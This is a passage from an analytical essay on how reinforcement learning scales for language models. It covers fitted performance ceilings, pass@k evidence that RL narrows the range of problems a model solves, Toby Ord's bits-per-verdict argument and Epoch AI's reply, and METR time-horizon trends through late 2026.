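For the standard ScaleRL run, the fit gave A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. After 8,000 GPU-hours, C_mid/C is 0.318, and 0.318^1.92 is 0.111. The model has therefore made 1/(1 + 0.111), or 90%, of its total gain. The table compares this run with one that used 2,048 rollouts per update instead of 768, for which A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours.

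| GPU-hours | Share of gain, 768 rollouts per update | Share of gain, 2,048 rollouts per update |
|---|---|---|
| 2,542 | 50% | 8% |
| 8,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 16,000 | 97% | 66% |
| 50,000 | 99.7% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 98% |

Extending the standard run from 16,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours would add only 3% of its total gain. The run with the larger batch is far behind at 8,000 GPU-hours but has the higher ceiling, so a developer who compared the two at that point would pick the wrong one.

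A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the largest run also closely predicted the next 50,000. A power law fitted to the same points, the usual curve for pretraining, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Identical runs gave ceilings that differed by up to about 0.02, so smaller differences mean little.

### What moved the ceiling

Some changes raised the ceiling a lot. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, because the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the weights had been computing slightly different probabilities. Replacing DAPO's rule for limiting updates also raised it substantially. Increasing the rollout limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but slowed early progress.

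Llama 4 Scout, a bigger model, had the highest ceiling, 0.710. It overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Other choices mainly changed training speed. These included how the trainer averages over tokens and whether it divides advantages by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Overlapping generation and updates also made training much faster.

Design choices don't divide cleanly into those that raise the ceiling and those that increase speed. When Khatri and colleagues removed one choice at a time from the finished recipe, every ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin. Even going back to DAPO's rule mostly reduced speed. Several of the choices probably prevent the same instabilities, so each matters less when the others are present. Unstable training may also partly explain the low ceilings of older recipes, since the starting recipe became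 unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

### The problems stayed the same

The formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training data. Khatri and colleagues used additional compute to train on the same problems more times, about 18 in the largest run. They did not vary the number of problems, their difficulty or the accuracy of the answer key. The 0.61 is therefore a ceiling for one model on one set of problems, and it could be higher or lower with a different supply of checked tasks.

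Two of their changes made better use of that supply. One excluded groups with identical rewards from each update, and the other permanently retired a problem once the policy solved it at least 90% of the time. Each raised the ceiling of the starting recipe. But retiring problems shrank the training set as the policy improved, because no new ones replaced them. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that a scalable reward has limited value if the model keeps encountering familiar situations.

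In one run, the team added programming tasks with tests. The mathematics ceiling was 0.595, compared with 0.610 without the added tasks. This difference is within the margin of error, so the tasks had little effect on the ceiling.

The checker could also affect the ceiling. Huang and colleagues found that three rule-based checkers rejected an average of 14% of right answers. If this checker rejected the same share, a measured pass rate of 0.61 would correspond to a true pass rate of 0.71. More training could close that gap only if the policy learned to write answers in a form the checker accepts.

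The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising after scores on other benchmarks had stopped improving.

### New abilities or better aim

A rising pass rate can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves ones it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model's solve rate on a problem is p, its chance of solving that problem at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

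Suppose that, before training, a model solves each of six problems in 40% of attempts and each of four others in 2%. Training raises the success rate on the six to 85% but lowers it on the four to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 51% |
| 4 | 55% | 60% |
| 16 | 71% | 61% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 69% |

With one attempt, the trained model is twice as good. With 256, it solves fewer problems than the model it started from.

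Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. Models trained with rewards from answer checks or tests beat their starting models at small k, but the starting models caught up and passed them at large k. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In a training run on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

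With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 23% of them right within 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing, showed the same crossover.

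They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, and can narrow the range of problems it solves. Six training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a Qwen model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its starting model at every k, presumably because those solutions contained methods the starting model lacked.

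The evidence for narrowing is good, but the claim that the starting model sets a permanent limit goes beyond what the experiments show. The main mathematics runs used problems from GSM8K and MATH, and the runs comparing algorithms used only eight rollouts per problem. At a 2% solve rate, 85% of groups of eight contain no success, so training seldom reinforces the rare solutions. Increasing the group to 32 rollouts raised pass@k slightly, but the starting model still scored higher. The paper leaves open whether much longer training would change this.

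ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu, Diao and colleagues, tried longer training. As Khatri and colleagues describe it, the team trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond those of the starting model. The run took 16,000 GPU-hours and needed several measures to keep the policy varied, including occasional resets. Because both training length and task range differed from those in the pass@k study, the result doesn't show which one mattered.

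*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can go beyond the starting model's abilities if it uses a curriculum, a planned progression of tasks. This could work because practice on easier problems may raise the solve rate on harder ones. At a solve rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one success, and at 2% the chance is 28%. AlphaProof's practice on easier variants of a hard problem relies on the same effect.

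Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) added that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not have done before with any number of attempts. It gives as examples many of the long software tasks that the nonprofit METR uses to evaluate AI models, but it includes no pass@k measurements for them.

On long tasks, the distinction between gaining new abilities and using existing ones more reliably becomes less useful. Suppose a task requires 100 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is under 1%. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. The model could already do each step, but for anyone who needs the whole task done, being able to complete it this often is a new ability.

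The value of pass@k also depends on supervision. The starting model's wider range is useful when the user has a proof checker, because they can sample 256 proofs and keep the valid one, but without a checker they have no way to know which answer is right.

### At most one bit per verdict

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, has argued that the problem lies in how little a verdict tells the model. A pass or fail carries at most one *bit*, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the solve rate is p, the average information is

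H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The information from a pass/fail outcome peaks at one bit when the probability of success, p, is 50%, and falls toward zero as success or failure becomes predictable. It doesn't depend on the length of the rollout. A million tokens can produce 100 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, roughly the length of early reasoning models' answers, or a single long attempt at a software task.

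| Solve rate | Bits per verdict | Bits per million tokens, short task | Bits per million tokens, long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 29 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8 | 0.08 |

In pretraining, the model predicts each token of existing text and then sees the correct one. Ord estimates in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining, or 3 million bits per million tokens. That is 30,000 times as much as the short task can provide and 3 million times as much as the long one can.

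By this measure, R1-Zero's 5.3 million verdicts carried at most 5.3 million bits, or two thirds of a megabyte. Pretraining supplies that much information in 1.8 million tokens, about a dozen novels. Yet R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose about fivefold. A small amount of information can evidently improve accuracy a lot when it selects among things the model can already do. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve.

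Ord acknowledges that the bit counts are upper limits and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether a solution worked is always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is of little use. Graders can also report more than a pass or fail. Marking each of ten steps right or wrong raises the maximum to ten bits per rollout, though someone has to supply the extra judgments.

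Ord guesses that the shortage of information limits breadth rather than depth. Pretraining improved models on thousands of subjects that nobody had targeted, whereas reinforcement learning may improve mainly the skills that labs choose to train. If so, labs need separate graded tasks for each new field.

### Ord's forecast and Epoch AI's reply

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published of AIME accuracy for o1, its first reasoning model. One shows accuracy as the model used more compute on each answer, and the other shows accuracy as its reinforcement learning continued. Using 100 times as much compute per answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much training raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

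At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone takes 10,000 times as much computing. A later chart combining o1 with its successor o3 showed a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, close to the same trend.

These increases were affordable because reinforcement learning started with so little computing. If it uses 1% as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining amount, or by 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times as much. Ord read a chart from xAI as showing that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Writing in October 2025, he expected perhaps one more tenfold increase before scaling stopped being cheap. After that, most gains would have to come from longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

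The information argument can't fully explain this poor scaling. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less informative per unit of compute, it would need 10,000 times as much compute to reach any given level, but each further tenfold increase would help as much as before. Diminishing returns require something to get worse during training. Rollouts that grow longer would have that effect, as would a fixed set of problems that the policy gradually masters.

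Epoch AI agreed that longer answers often take less compute to improve results, but considered the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the slopes depend on a few points from one company. Better methods can also change the slope. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's, although those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's.

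The objection is fair, but that study also gives Ord some support. The standard ScaleRL run went from half to 90% of its gain with only about three times as much computing, then flattened. Efficient training on a fixed set of problems reached its ceiling sooner.

The reply also disputed how long the extra cost of each answer lasts. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. After accounting for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell by a factor of three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five per year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the overall trend is a factor of five to ten per year.

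The essay suggests that "better and more diverse RL tasks and environments" probably account for much of the progress since o1 and o3, but it does not measure their contribution.

### Time horizons in late 2026

A year after Ord's forecast, models were still improving quickly. METR measures progress with the *50% time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent is expected to complete 50% of the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements and added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable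 Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months on the chart before this update, or grew eightfold per year, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons appears more robust than the horizons themselves. In its January update, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

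Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. According to Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, OpenAI's o3 had already reached a time horizon of about an hour and a half in 2025, so the easy progress below 30 minutes can't explain the growth since then.

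Models appear to have shorter time horizons in everyday work than on METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from the chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Progress has also been weaker where grading is hard. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, and cautioned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

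### Many causes, one trend

A supervision bottleneck would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Labs have deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, so these subjects may have received more computing and better pretraining data as well as better graders. Judgment may also be harder to learn from any source.

A time horizon measures the finished model, so it combines the effects of all these changes and does not separate them. The horizon would grow eightfold in a year if better tasks, more reinforcement learning and better pretraining each doubled it, or if one of them alone multiplied it by eight. An outsider comparing the smaller model with Llama 4 Scout could easily be misled about the cause of the improvement, because the ceiling rises from 0.61 to 0.71 although the problems and the checker are the same.

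*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that models such as GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes when they had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, and that this horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The ordinary horizon's much faster growth seems to depend on long reasoning and tool use, both of which reinforcement learning trains. This is only partial evidence of what reinforcement learning contributes, because long reasoning also takes more computing per answer and the two horizons were measured on different tasks.

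AI's own contribution to research also makes it harder to measure what more reinforcement learning buys. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's study of Anthropic's progress in the autumn of 2026. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) instead attributes part of the acceleration to reinforcement learning having made progress easier. Both explanations could be right, since AI systems doing research could spend their time building reinforcement learning environments and fixing graders.

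Outsiders can't settle this from published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

A direct test would train several copies of the same model with the same amount of computing, varying only the number of tasks or the checker's error rate. Comparing the fitted ceilings would show how much supervision contributes. Khatri and colleagues list training data among the subjects for future scaling laws. Each curve could take 16,000 GPU-hours, as much as each of their runs that removed a single choice. At the illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that is $32,000 per curve, about the price of 16 tasks at the top of the usual range.
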